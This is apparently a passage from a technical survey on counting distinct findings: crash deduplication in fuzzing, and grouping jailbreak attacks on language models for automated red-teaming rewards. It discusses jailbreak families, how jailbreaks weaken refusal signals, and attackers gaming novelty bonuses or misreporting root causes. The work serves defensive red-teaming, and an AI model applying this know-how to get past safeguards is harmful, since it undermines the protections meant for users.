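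Read literally, the fix test would make nearly all of these jailbreaks the same weakness, which is doubtful for two reasons. First, subtracting a random vector of the same size also lowered the success rate, to between 57% and 71%, so some jailbreaks fail when almost anything disturbs the model. Second, the subtraction test used only jailbreak prompts, so the results don't show whether the altered models would still answer harmless questions.

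*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) includes that check. Its repair bypasses the layers (successive stages of the model's computation) that show strong signs of a jailbreak. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreak prompts and preserved normal behaviour on 94 of 100 harmless ones. However, the paper counted a jailbreak as stopped even if the model's answer was merely disrupted, so some of the 78 prompts may have failed only because the model stopped making sense.

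Other evidence suggests that jailbreaks work through separate mechanisms. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) used probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. The researchers repeatedly trained probes on nine of ten effective attacks and tested them on the tenth. Average accuracy on the unfamiliar attack was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than random guessing. Probes transferred better on a Mistral model that had no safety training.

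Ball and colleagues also found signs of more than one mechanism. Most effective jailbreaks weakened the model's internal signal that a request was harmful, but the size of this effect did not correspond to how well they worked. On one model, a role-play jailbreak succeeded 97% of the time, although it seemed to weaken the signal less than others. An attack might also leave the signal in place and prevent the refusal that should follow. *Jailbreak Context Lingers* (2026) cites research showing that models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate internal directions.

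These results are compatible if different attacks interfere with the model in different ways but all have to prevent a refusal. Subtracting a vector could restore the refusal without correcting whatever each attack exploited. Similarly, a check just before the crashing function in the earlier example would stop crashes caused by several unrelated faults, but they would still be separate bugs. A shared internal mechanism is therefore useful to defenders but weak evidence that two attacks are duplicates.

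### Objections to the fix test for models

The main difficulty is that a repair to a model is rarely minimal. Klees and colleagues could read a commit and split it into five fixes. Fine-tuning changes many parameters at once, and no one can separate the changes that block attacks using fictional framings from those that block attacks using ciphers. Adding a filter leaves the target model unchanged, but a fine-tuned filter is just as hard to divide into separate fixes.

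A repair may also stop attacks only by making the model refuse more requests. A model that refused every request would stop all attacks, and the fix test would count them all as one weakness. Developers can guard against this by limiting refusals of harmless requests. Peng and colleagues set the threshold of their fine-tuned filter to keep its refusal rate the same as before the repair, but they suspect that the filter did well on harmless requests partly because its training included conversations from the same collection they used to measure refusals.

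Attack success rates also fall by degrees, whereas a repaired program usually stops crashing on the affected inputs. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a target mainly on fictional framings, jailbreaks in another style succeeded about 40% less often. Whether the two kinds of attack count as the same depends entirely on how large a drop the cutoff requires.

Attacks that combine techniques also complicate the count. Suppose one attack uses fiction, another uses a cipher, and a third uses both. A repair against fiction might stop the first and third, and a repair against ciphers might stop the second and third. If a tester merges every pair that shares a repair, all three end up in one group, even though no single repair stops both of the first two attacks. It would be better to list the permitted repairs in advance and count the fewest needed to stop every finding, which is two in this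 example.

The best reply to these objections is to accept that two attacks on a model are the same only relative to a stated repair. A description of the repair would need to include the training method, the number of examples and generated variants, the permitted rise in refusals of harmless requests, the drop in success that counts as stopping an attack, and the version of the defence. The version matters because *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that keeps learning from newly observed prompts, so two attacks that need separate repairs one month might not need them the next.

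A count made this way is useful to the developer making the repairs, because it estimates how many such repairs the findings require. It is less useful for comparing attackers tested by different developers, because a developer with a broader method of repair will report fewer distinct weaknesses from the same findings. The count also comes too late for most rewards, since training an attacker requires a score within seconds and a developer may take days to build and test a repair. Automated systems therefore usually have to rely on symptoms, paths and techniques instead.

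## Grouping program crashes by cause

A fuzzer can save thousands of crashing inputs in a day, long before anyone has fixed a bug. Grouping tools therefore compare evidence from each crash, such as the branches the program took or the functions it was running when it stopped. These tools can *overcount* by splitting one bug into several groups, or *undercount* by merging several bugs into one group.

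### Coverage profiles

AFL, the fuzzer in the experiment by Klees and colleagues, records the edges that each run takes. An edge is a direct step from one block of code to another, such as from an "if" test to the code that runs when the test succeeds. AFL counts a crash as unique if the run took an edge that no earlier crash had taken, or if it missed an edge that every earlier crash had taken.

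Grouping crashes by their route through the program works if different bugs lie on different routes, but many differences in route have nothing to do with a bug. Klees and colleagues describe a short program that checks whether its input begins with "a" and then calls the same faulty function either way. AFL would count two unique crashes, although the program has only one bug.

AFL's count can also depend on the order in which crashes arrive. Suppose one crash takes edge 1, another takes edge 2, and a third takes both. In that order, AFL counts two unique crashes, because the third adds no new edge and has every edge the first two shared. If the crash with both edges arrives first, AFL counts all three as unique.

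Some bugs even add new edges. *FirmReBugger* (Duong, Chesser and colleagues, 2026) examines fuzzers for firmware, the software built into devices such as thermostats and drones. Firmware lacks many of the protections that stop an ordinary program after memory corruption, so a bug can send a run into code that it could not otherwise reach. On one thermostat program, a fuzzer reached more than 35% of the code it covered by exploiting a single bug. Crashes from that bug could look unique if the runs took different paths through that code.

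### Call stacks and how many frames to hash

A program's call stack is the list of function calls that have not yet finished, and each entry is a frame. A stack hash condenses the most recent frames into a short code, so a tool can quickly check whether two crashes share those frames. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the widely used fuzzing tools AFL++ and ClusterFuzz both group crashes by hashing call stacks.

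Whoever sets up the hash has to choose how many frames to include. Manès and colleagues found tools that use one, three, five or all of them. The formatting program from the previous section shows how much this choice matters. When it crashes, its most recent frames, newest first, are `output`, `prepare`, the faulty function `format`, and whichever function called `format`, either `f` or `g`.

- **Three frames** give the right answer. Both crashes have the same hash, because the difference between `f` and `g` lies further down the stack.
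- **Five frames** split the bug. One hash now includes `f` and the other includes `g`, so the tool counts two bugs.
- **Two frames** can merge bugs. The hash includes only `output` and `prepare`, so if a second faulty function also damages text before calling `prepare`, its crashes get the same hash as those caused by `format`.

Three is the right number here only because `format` is the third frame. A large program has bugs at many depths, so no single number suits them all.

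If the faulty function has already finished, its frame is no longer on the stack, so no setting can include it. Manès and colleagues mention bugs that overwrite part of the program's memory but cause no crash until an unrelated function asks for more memory. The hash is then based on the unrelated function. They also note that stack hashing assumes similar crashes have similar causes, and they knew of no direct test of that assumption.

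Tools also differ in what they keep from each stack frame. Hashing only function names groups together crashes at different lines of the same function, while adding line numbers separates them. Some tools compute both a coarse hash from function names and a finer one from the whole stack with line numbers.

To make its hash-like signatures stable, the benchmark by Sheng and colleagues removes frames that belong to the sanitizer, the harness or system libraries, then removes function parameters and repeated names and keeps up to three functions. It also counts a crash only if three runs of the same input produce the same signature. One input made functions call each other until the program ran out of stack space, but it earned no credit because each run stopped at a different point in the cycle. The researchers preferred stable signatures to root-cause analysis, which they considered impractical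 to do by hand for every crash.

### Testing both methods on cxxfilt

Klees and colleagues traced nearly all of 57,142 crashing inputs to nine fixes, which also allowed them to test stack hashes. The inputs came from 24-hour runs of AFL and AFLFast on cxxfilt, a tool that turns the encoded names in compiled C++ programs back into readable ones.

To find the fix for each input, the researchers built a version of cxxfilt for each of the 812 later changes to its source files and ran every input on every version.

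The nine fixes left out 98 inputs that still crashed the latest version and four that stopped crashing after changes with no visible connection to the crash. Without the 98, AFL's coverage rule had counted 57,044 unique crashes for nine bugs. Hashes of the top three frames reduced this to 595, about 66 per bug. (That total counts a hash once for each bug that produced it.)

| Bug | Crashing inputs | Stack hashes | Hashes shared with other groups |
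|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
| D | 12,672 | 159 | 40 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 232 | 15 | 14 |
| A | 228 | 9 | 7 |
| C | 106 | 24 | 3 |
| I | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Stack hashing overcounted far less than coverage profiles did, but about 16% of the hashes matched crashes from more than one bug. Bug G produced only two crashes, and both had hashes that also came from other bugs. A tester who kept one crash per hash could have thrown away all evidence of G. In five cases, a bug's only crash had a hash that also matched another bug.

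Bugs B, D and E caused 98% of the crashes that the researchers traced to a fix. Every run found these three bugs, but none found all nine. The number of crashes in a run thus depended mostly on how often the fuzzer hit these easy bugs, and was at best weakly related to the number of bugs found.

This distorted the comparison between the two fuzzers. AFLFast's lead over AFL in unique crashes had a p-value of 10^-10. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the fuzzers were equally good. AFLFast's lead in bugs had a p-value of 0.066, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so that lead could more easily be due to chance.

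The repairs are also an imperfect standard. The researchers checked them with sanitizers, which miss some memory errors, and may have overlooked separate fixes within one change. Such mistakes could hardly explain a count thousands of times too high, but they matter more for the 16% figure, which comes from only nine bugs in one program. Klees and colleagues left open whether other programs would give similar results, so the experiment is best treated as a 2018 baseline.

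### Tracing the bad value or isolating the fault

A tool can look for the cause of each crash instead of comparing symptoms. Manès and colleagues describe RETracer, which starts from a crash dump, a copy of the program's memory at the time of the crash. RETracer finds the pointer (a stored memory address) that caused the crash, then traces back to the instruction that gave it the bad value. It repeats this until it identifies a function to blame, and groups crashes by that function. In the formatting program, this would ideally lead from `output` back to `format`, whichever function had called `format`.

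RETracer's developers reported that it put millions of Internet Explorer crashes into one group, while stack hashing had spread them over many. However, according to *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2026), RETracer can analyse only some types of crash. The paper also describes a method by van Tonder and colleagues that resembles an automated fix test. It applies a rough repair to the program and groups together the crashes that this prevents, but someone has to write a suitable repair by hand for each type of bug.

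Joshy and Le (2022), in *FuzzerAid*, take the opposite approach, keeping the bug and removing as much of the program around it as possible. The small program that remains is called a fault signature. FuzzerAid builds one as follows:

1. It runs one crashing input and records which statements the program executes.
2. It extracts the functions that contain those statements, adds the definitions they need, and builds them into a smaller program that still crashes.
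3. It removes further statements for as long as the smaller program crashes at the same place with the same symptoms.

FuzzerAid then runs the other crashing inputs on this signature. If an input causes the same type of failure at the same place with the same call stack, FuzzerAid adds it to the group. Otherwise, FuzzerAid uses it to create a new signature.

One bug can still have several signatures if the program can reach it by different routes. In a final step, FuzzerAid therefore scores each pair of signatures by averaging the similarity of their code and the overlap between the functions in their call stacks. It merges pairs that score at least 0.7.

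The test used 3,020 crashes from 15 known bugs in four projects: the text-based browser w3m, the database SQLite, the audio library libmad and the compression library libarchive. FuzzerAid made 55 signatures of 52 to 340 lines each and merged them into 17 groups. It placed 2,995 crashes correctly and failed to build signatures for the other 25, so no crash ended up in another bug's group. There were two more groups than bugs because two groups for SQLite bugs narrowly missed the score for merging.

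Joshy and Le ran existing tools on the same crashes. A coverage-based tool supplied with AFL reported 1,276 groups. CERT-BFF, a fuzzer that groups crashes by stack hash, reported 159 groups when it hashed five frames and 40 when it hashed one. The shorter hash reduced overcounting here, since a single bug in w3m accounted for 89 of the 159 groups but only seven of the 40. Both settings still undercounted by merging the two libarchive bugs.

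These results probably overstate somewhat how well FuzzerAid works. To get enough crashes from known bugs, the researchers started AFL, for each bug, from an input that triggered it and had AFL look for variations. They also initially selected no more than 250 crashes per bug, which removed much of the imbalance that Klees and colleagues had found. An ordinary fuzzing run contains more bugs with only one or two crashes each, and those are the easiest to lose. FuzzerAid also works only on C programs, and the researchers left out four SQLite bugs that they could not reproduce with its tracing tool.

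### Comparing crash reports by meaning

GPTrace groups crashes using a language model's embeddings. It prepares three texts for each crash: the full stack trace, a shorter trace without function arguments, and the sanitizer's report without its copy of the trace. It embeds each text, scales the three vectors to the same length, and adds them, so features present in more than one text have more influence.

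GPTrace then looks for dense clusters of vectors. The clustering algorithm needs a threshold for how close two crashes have to be, and GPTrace tries many thresholds. Among the results with dense, stable clusters, it selects the one with the fewest groups. Herter and colleagues justify this choice by arguing that a bug hidden in another bug's group will probably show up again once developers have fixed that other bug.

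GPTrace was tested against three other methods on an existing collection of crashes from 14 C and C++ programs. After duplicate labels were merged and crashes that could not be reproduced were left out, the collection had about 327,000 crashes from 50 bugs. Of the other methods, Crashwalk hashes the whole call stack, DeFault looks for blocks of code that are unusually common in crashing runs, and Igor looks for a shorter path to each crash and then compares the paths.

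For each bug, the researchers counted how many groups beyond the first contained its crashes (overcounting) and how many other bugs shared a group with it (undercounting). A perfect method would score zero on both. The table gives the average scores and the total number of groups across all 14 programs.

| Method | Groups for 50 bugs | Overcounting score | Undercounting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTrace | 75 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
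| Crashwalk | 1,213 | 24.9 | 0.5 |
| DeFault | 28 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Igor | 40 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

DeFault's and Igor's group totals look closer to the true number of bugs than Crashwalk's, but both methods grouped crashes from many different bugs together. GPTrace avoided almost all of Crashwalk's splitting of single bugs across groups, but it merged different bugs slightly more. The total can be correct even when some crashes are in the wrong group. On the image tool tiffcp, GPTrace produced six groups for six bugs, but 15% of the crashes were in groups where another bug was more common.

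A few bugs caused most of Crashwalk's errors. Among the three bug types it split most often, nine of the 32 bugs caused most of the overcounting. The program could reach each of these nine by many routes, and every small difference in the call stack produced a new hash. The number of routes seemed to matter much more than the type of bug.

One program, xmllint, accounts for 825 of Crashwalk's 1,213 groups, although it has only eight bugs in the collection. GPTrace made 22 groups for it. With either of two other embedding models, GPTrace put every xmllint crash into one group. That single group had a higher overall accuracy score, the F-measure, than the 22 groups (74% versus 68%), even though it didn't separate any of the eight bugs. The F-measure weights each bug by its number of crashes, and one bug caused 79% of the xmllint crashes. A method can therefore score well by grouping a common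 bug correctly while losing rare ones. The counting scores above treat every bug equally and are a better guide to how a method would distribute rewards.

GPTrace might do worse on private code, because the embedding models had probably seen information about these well-known programs during training. The comparison with DeFault is also uncertain, because its source code was not available and Herter and colleagues wrote their own version from its description. Like the cxxfilt experiment, though, their results on 14 programs show that stack hashes can greatly overcount bugs.

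### When timing and memory layout mislead

Firmware adds a source of variation that ordinary programs mostly lack. A device's hardware can interrupt the running program at almost any moment, for example when a sensor has new data. The processor then runs a function called an interrupt handler before returning to the program.

Duong and colleagues describe two crashes caused by the same bug in an interrupt handler. In the second run, the interrupt arrived slightly later, after the program had entered another function. That function therefore appeared in the call stack, and the two crashes got different hashes even though the fuzzer hadn't found a new route to the bug.

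In the other example, the reverse happens and two bugs produce one symptom. A program called Gateway has two buffers close together in memory, each with an overflow bug. Either overflow can damage the same function pointer, which stores the address of a function to run. The program then crashes at the same place when it uses the pointer. Some firmware fuzzers group crashes by the current instruction and the function's return address. That rule would merge the two bugs, and a developer who fixed one overflow would leave the other in place.

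To avoid both errors, FirmReBugger uses a precise description of each known bug. It replays saved inputs in an emulator, which imitates the device's processor, and checks whether the conditions for each bug occur. In the Gateway example, it can detect which buffer overflowed before the crash. The replay happens after fuzzing, so the fuzzer cannot use the descriptions as hints.

The collection has 313 such descriptions for 61 programs, and the researchers used it to compare nine firmware fuzzers. Because someone has to understand a bug before describing it, the method can score a benchmark but cannot recognise a previously unseen bug.

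### Language models as judges of duplicates

Language-model agents often submit a written explanation along with a crashing input, which gives a judge more evidence than a stack trace does. In DeepBinary, the benchmark described in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), an agent must submit a program that causes a crash, instructions for running it, and a root-cause analysis. The benchmark first replays the crash on fresh virtual machines. A language model then compares the report with earlier unique reports from the same campaign, including their analyses and call stacks.

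The model may call two reports duplicates only if the evidence shows that they have the same earliest defective operation, so that one minimal fix would block both. Applied correctly, this rule would handle all the cases above. The formatting program has one such operation, the damage done in `format`, and Gateway has two, one for each buffer.

But the analysis comes from the agent that would get credit for the bug. The agent could put the first error of an old bug in the wrong place, either by mistake or because training rewarded it for doing so. DeepBinary limits this problem by rejecting any analysis that contradicts the replay. A replay may still be consistent with more than one explanation, especially if the crash happens long after the original error.

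Honest reports can be hard to match too. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) compared several models that look for vulnerabilities and found that they often described the same root cause in different words or placed it at different locations. Some reports also combined several causes. Comparing these reports as a whole would hide some of their bugs, so the researchers first split them into separate claims. They then matched each claim to a reviewed list of bugs, using the rule that one bug needs one fix.

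The study also ranked findings by how well the evidence confirmed them. At the second-highest level, the same attack had to work on the vulnerable code and fail on the patched code. The highest level required confirmation from a maintainer or a CVE record. A working patch is better evidence than a judge's opinion of what one minimal fix would do, although a single patch can fix more than one bug.

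A model told to apply the fix test may apply it incorrectly. Researchers could check this with crashes whose repairs are known, as Klees and colleagues did for stack hashes. The sample would need many rare bugs and misleading pairs like the one in Gateway. Otherwise, a model that recognised only the most common bugs could score well, as a single group did on xmllint.

Patches might also help correct the groups later. *PatchIsland* notes that existing tools group crashes separately from the stage that generates patches. A system that already generates patches can rerun the other crashing inputs on the patched program. If one patch stops crashes from different groups, those crashes may share a cause, and if a crash in the same group continues, that group may contain a second bug.

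### What splitting and merging do to a reward

Overcounting means finders get paid for variants of the same bug. If every unique crash in the cxxfilt experiment had earned one payment, finders would have received 31,103 payments for bug B and two for bug G. With one payment per stack hash, they would still have received up to 362 for B. A finder could therefore earn more from one easy bug than from the other eight combined.

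Even if grouping only occasionally splits one bug into several groups, producing variants can earn more than searching for something new. In the invented example from the first section, variants of a known attack succeed in 80% of attempts and searches find something new in 2%. If each new group earns a reward, the two strategies earn the same when only one in 40 successful variants lands in a new group (0.80 / 40 = 0.02). Bug B averaged about one new hash per 86 crashing inputs, a rate that would favour searching. But new hashes probably appeared more often early on, and an agent rewarded for new hashes might deliberately produce them, which AFL did not.

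Undercounting leaves a real discovery unrewarded. If a finder reports bug B first and then reaches bug G through a crash with the same hash, the system marks G as a duplicate. Reinforcement learning would then treat this discovery like a failed attempt and give the attacker no reason to explore that part of the program further. This affects rare bugs most, because a common bug usually has other hashes that can still earn a reward, while both of G's hashes also belonged to other bugs.

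The argument that a hidden bug will reappear after a repair is therefore more reassuring for a developer than for a finder. Once B is fixed, the developer can rerun the old crashes and discover G. The finder earns nothing for G unless the system corrects its earlier decision or the finder triggers G again after the repair. If no one repairs the target during training, the finder may never be rewarded for G.

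## Grouping attacks on language models

An attack on a language model leaves no call stack, so a tool that groups attacks usually has only their text to compare. That text combines a request with a technique. In *The Art of the Jailbreak*, Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) applied 912 jailbreak strategies to 125 harmful requests, producing 114,000 prompts. Grouping these by request would give 125 groups, and grouping by strategy would give 912. A tool that merges only identical prompts could report all 114,000 as distinct.

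### Shared word sequences

The simplest approach compares wording. Self-BLEU, a common measure adapted from a machine translation score, checks how many short word sequences in each attack also occur in the other attacks in the set, then averages the results. A high average means that the attacks repeat one another's phrases.

The harmless prompt "Tell me a story about a locksmith" contains five three-word sequences. Four of them also appear in "Tell me a story about a banker", which has a different subject, but none appear in "Write a short tale featuring a locksmith", which asks for nearly the same thing.

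Word overlap therefore detects copied templates but misses rewording. An attacker model can easily reword, as Tava's attackers did.

### Embeddings and a similarity threshold

Comparing embeddings can detect a reworded attack, but someone still has to choose how similar two attacks must be to count as duplicates. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) treats attacks as distinct if their cosine similarity is below 0.75. The researchers gave each attack method 30 tries per request and measured how often it found at least one distinct success, at least two, and so on up to five. They averaged the five rates into one score.

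Against the open model Vicuna-7B, the paper's own method scored 88.1%. PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly revises its attacks, scored 59.5%, and AutoDAN, which evolves prompts from jailbreaks written by people, scored 19.4%. A method that always finds one successful attack but never a second, different one would score 20%, so AutoDAN was producing near-duplicates. The ordinary attack success rate did not reveal this, because it was between 89% and 95% for all three methods.

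A threshold like this works best when all the attacks make the same request, because similarity depends more on the request than on the technique. Song and colleagues made four comparisons, and their averages in the first section come from one of them. They took 50 requests from AdvBench and techniques from two lists: five from *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, by Dabas and colleagues (2026), and nine from PAP, a list of persuasion techniques. A language model wrote an attack for each combination of request and technique, and two embedding models converted the attacks into vectors. The table gives the average similarity between pairs of attacks.

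| Technique list | Embedding model | Same request and technique | Same request only | Same technique only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Déjà Vu* | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.717 | 0.649 | 0.347 |
| *Adversarial Déjà Vu* | text-embedding-3-large | 0.684 | 0.595 | 0.401 |
| PAP | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.705 | 0.607 | 0.392 |
| PAP | text-embedding-3-large | 0.682 | 0.553 | 0.388 |

Changing the request lowered similarity 2.3 to 5.4 times as much as changing the technique did. Two attacks that use different techniques for the same request can therefore look like duplicates. Adjusting the similarity threshold does not help, because a threshold low enough to merge most attacks that share only a technique will also merge most attacks that share only a request.

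But the topic does not always dominate the embedding. AutoDAN's successful attacks on Vicuna-7B had an average similarity of 0.969 even though they covered many different requests. When a long template surrounds a short request, the template probably determines most of the embedding. In Song and colleagues' test, the model wrote a new prompt for each combination, so the topic could influence the whole text.

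Embedding scores can also rise without any useful change in the attacks. Beutel and colleagues found that an attacker could easily increase its measured diversity by adding arbitrary text, so they penalised long attacks. One earlier method in their comparison scored as fairly diverse, but its attacks looked much the same to a human reader.

### Removing the request from the comparison

Beutel and colleagues describe two attacks that each ask for a satirical opinion piece with a how-to headline, directed at different groups of people. The attacks have almost identical form despite their different goals. To compare form alone, the researchers used the embeddings of plain example requests to estimate which directions represented the goal, then removed those directions from every attack's embedding.

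For example, suppose each embedding has only two numbers. The first depends on the topic (4 for fraud, −4 for hacking) and the second on the technique (1 for fiction, −1 for a cipher).

| Attack | Original embedding | Topic removed, techniques evenly mixed | Topic removed, techniques unevenly mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, fiction | (4, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) |
| Fraud, cipher | (4, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, −1.5) |
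| Hacking, fiction | (−4, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.5) |
| Hacking, cipher | (−4, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, −0.5) |

The two fictional attacks are 8 units apart, while the two fraud attacks are only 2 apart, so a tool that compares distances would group the attacks by topic. If both techniques are equally common for each topic, the fraud attacks average (4, 0) and the hacking attacks average (−4, 0). The line between these averages is the topic direction. Removing it sets each attack's first coordinate to zero, which puts the two fictional attacks at the same point.

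Song and colleagues remove the request with a method called least-squares concept erasure, introduced in *LEACE* (2023). That paper proves that no linear classifier, meaning one that adds up weighted numbers from the embedding, can predict the topic better than a constant guess exactly when every topic has the same average embedding. The method makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible:

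1. It rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions.
2. It removes the directions in which the topic averages differ.
3. It reverses the rescaling.

Two topics differ in at most one such direction. Song and colleagues first fitted the method to attacks on 104 requests, which can differ in up to 103 directions.

Removal works less well when some techniques are more common for some topics. Suppose three quarters of the fraud attacks use fiction and three quarters of the hacking attacks use a cipher. The averages become (4, 0.5) and (−4, −0.5), so removing the difference between topics also removes part of the difference between techniques. As the last column of the table shows, the fraud attack that uses fiction is now as close to the hacking attack that uses a cipher as to the one that uses fiction.

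*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for pairs of yes-or-no labels. If two labels are associated, removing one from the whole collection either destroys the linear signal for the other or leaves traces of the first among items that share the second label. The experiments used embeddings of photographs and chest X-rays, so applying the result to attacks is an inference. But attack labels are probably associated too, since Hossain and colleagues found some less common techniques concentrated in particular kinds of cyberattack.

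Even an imperfect removal can change how varied an attacker's prompts appear. Song and colleagues scored the variety of each attacker's AdvBench prompts from 0 to 1, using half the average cosine distance between prompts. They pooled the prompts, so most pairs involved two different requests.

| Attacker | Variety before removing the request | Variety after |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 0.305 | 0.004 |
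| SEMA | 0.338 | 0.174 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 0.406 | 0.193 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.372 | 0.243 |
| CoFiBreak | 0.372 | 0.363 |

Nearly all of ADV-LLM's apparent variety came from the requests it was given. AutoDAN-Turbo and CoFiBreak had the same score before the removal but very different ones after it. CoFiBreak had an advantage because its training rewarded distance between embeddings after a similar removal, although the final scores used a different embedding model. Song and colleagues acknowledge that traces of the request may remain in forms that a linear classifier cannot detect.

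*Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (2025) groups attacks by the difference in meaning between the plain request and the full prompt.

### Clusters

Researchers can also cluster attacks by their embeddings, as GPTrace does with crashes. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) uses HDBSCAN, a clustering method that leaves isolated embeddings ungrouped. It sets the minimum cluster size to 15, so even an unusual technique could not form its own cluster if it had succeeded fewer than 15 times.

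The number of clusters also depends on how many attacks there are. The researchers clustered the successful requests from two versions of their attacker and found 14 clusters for one and 24 for the other. The version with 24 had more successes, and its clusters were narrower in meaning. Its higher count was not evidence of broader coverage, because both versions covered a similar range of harms and this one concentrated more on medical and health topics.

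Clustering helps describe a large collection of attacks after testing, but it is less suited to deciding whether the latest attack is new, because a new weakness usually first appears as a single finding, and one finding is too few to form a cluster.

### Lists of techniques

A judge model can instead match each attack to a list of named techniques. The early lists differed partly because researchers built them from different material. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) describes a list of ten patterns found by sorting 78 prompts from a single website, and bases its own list on the strategies of expert users.

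*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) lists 17 attack mechanisms in eight categories and four families. Each attack gets only one label, for its dominant mechanism. This prevents double counting and makes releases of the benchmark easier to compare. However, an attack that adds a new trick to a familiar one may get the familiar trick's label.

*Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) labels technique and intent separately and allows several labels per attack. One of its examples is a short prompt that combines three techniques. *Guarding the Guardrails* has a label for dialogues in which people succeeded by simply asking. Without such a label, a judge may credit a technique that the attacker never used.

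Researchers can also build a list of techniques from data. *WildTeaming at Scale* describes 35 techniques that researchers identified by hand in about 200 jailbreak attempts from chatbot logs. GPT-4 then looked for these and any new techniques in about 16,850 prompts and recorded 105,438 uses, more than six per prompt. The same technique sometimes had very different names, so the researchers clustered the definitions rather than the names, which left 5,688 techniques.

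Even a list this large may be far from complete. The two chat collections behind it produced 2,526 and 3,903 clusters, for a total of 6,429, but the combined list has 5,688. Only about 740 clusters therefore seem to have appeared in both, though this estimate is rough because combining the collections can change the clusters. Either each collection contained many techniques that the other lacked, or the clustering often put different descriptions of the same technique in separate clusters.

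In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas and colleagues list 397 "skills", some of which are not techniques in the usual sense. One is asking where to obtain illegal goods, which is closer to a topic, and another is openly asking for help with something illegal. An attacker could therefore use more skills just by changing what it asks for. Embeddings have the same problem.

A list of attack techniques is more useful if later attacks only combine techniques already on it. Song and colleagues assigned at least one of seven broad categories to nearly 99% of the conversations their attacker produced in training. This is weak evidence that the attacks contained nothing new, because categories that broad can include many unfamiliar tricks. A better test would be to freeze a detailed list on a certain date, have people examine later attacks, and count how many need a new entry.

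### How far to trust the judge

To label attacks with the 397 entries, Song and colleagues compared each message's embedding with those of the entries and gave GPT-4o-mini the 20 closest. The model could choose several entries but had to support each with an exact quotation of at least 15 characters. A similar check during training rejected 0.7% to 1.7% of labels.

The quotation requirement stops a judge from inventing evidence, but the judge can still misread a real passage. The shortlist may also cause errors, because embeddings respond strongly to topic. The 20 closest entries may match a message's subject better than its technique, and the judge cannot choose an entry outside the shortlist.

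Hossain and colleagues compared machine labels with human ones. Six language models voted on which of 14 types of cyberattack each harmful prompt involved. Two experts then labelled 300 prompts. Most of the models had agreed on half of these, and only three of the six had agreed on the other half. The experts agreed with each other on 72.6% of the prompts. The models' majority label matched one expert's label on 54.2% and the other's on 64.8%. Where the experts agreed, the majority label matched theirs 71.1% of the time.

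Agreement varied widely between categories. Where the experts agreed on keylogging, the models always matched them. The experts agreed on only 29.5% of social engineering prompts. For attacks using USB devices, they agreed 97.2% of the time, but the models never chose the experts' label.

Hossain and colleagues conclude that unanimous model votes are a reliable substitute for expert judgement. The 71.1% figure does not establish this, because it covers cases in which the experts were unanimous, whether or not the models were. The sample also deliberately included many difficult prompts, so agreement may be higher on the full collection. The labels described the goal of an attack, and the models assigned them to plain requests. Labelling an attack's technique is probably no easier, since one prompt can use several techniques.

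If a judge always labels USB attacks as malware, the count loses a category, whereas scattered errors add categories. Suppose an attacker uses one technique 200 times and the judge mislabels 5% of the attempts. If the ten errors all produce different labels, the attacker appears to have used 11 techniques.

### Coarse and fine lists

A coarse list of attack families can hide new weaknesses. Suppose an attacker discovered a new kind of fictional framing that needed its own repair. It would fall into the large family in *Guarding the Guardrails* that already includes fictional scenarios, so the number of families found would stay the same.

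A fine-grained list of techniques can count trivial changes as discoveries. The techniques in *WildTeaming at Scale* include minor changes in style and formatting, and one prompt can contain many of them. Against Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN's successful attacks used 36 techniques from the list and PAIR's used 27, even though AutoDAN almost never found a second distinct attack on the same request. AutoDAN's long templates probably each contained many techniques, so even similar templates produced a high count.

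The problem gets worse if every new pair of mechanisms counts as a discovery, because an attacker can keep making discoveries by recombining techniques it already knows. A list of 17 mechanisms has 136 possible pairs, and a list of 397 has 78,606.

The fix test can help a developer choose how finely to divide a list. If a filter trained on attacks from one entry also stops those from another, without refusing more harmless requests, the developer can merge the two entries. If many attacks within one entry still get past a filter trained on that entry, it may need splitting. Testing hundreds of entries would take a lot of work, but a developer could start with the most common ones.

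Testers can also use different lists for training and evaluation. Song and colleagues rewarded their attacker using seven categories and then evaluated it with the 397-entry list, so the attacker could not raise its final count merely by learning the boundaries between the seven categories. But the judges for both lists were small OpenAI models, which may make some of the same mistakes.

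## Bonuses for attacks that differ from earlier ones

A developer can discourage an attacker from repeating itself by paying extra for attacks that are unlike others. In the simplest form, an attack x earns

total reward = R(x) + w × N(x)

where R(x) is the reward for success, N(x) scores how different the attack is, and w is the weight of that score. The extra payment is a novelty bonus if N compares the attack with earlier ones, and a diversity bonus if it compares attacks from the same batch. Either way, N usually measures text. The developer wants new weaknesses but pays for unusual wording, and much of the work on these bonuses tries to narrow that gap.

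### What a bonus has to outweigh

In the invented example from the first section, variants of a known attack succeed in 80% of attempts, and searches for new attacks succeed in 2%. Suppose variants get a novelty score of 0.1 and searches get 0.9. If w is the weight on the novelty score, the average reward is 0.80 + 0.1w for a variant and 0.02 + 0.9w for a search, so searches earn more when w exceeds 0.975.

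But the attacker can also write strange text that never succeeds. If that text gets the full novelty score of 1, it earns a reward of w, which is more than searching earns once w exceeds 0.2. A bonus large enough to stop the repetition would therefore teach the attacker to write nonsense.

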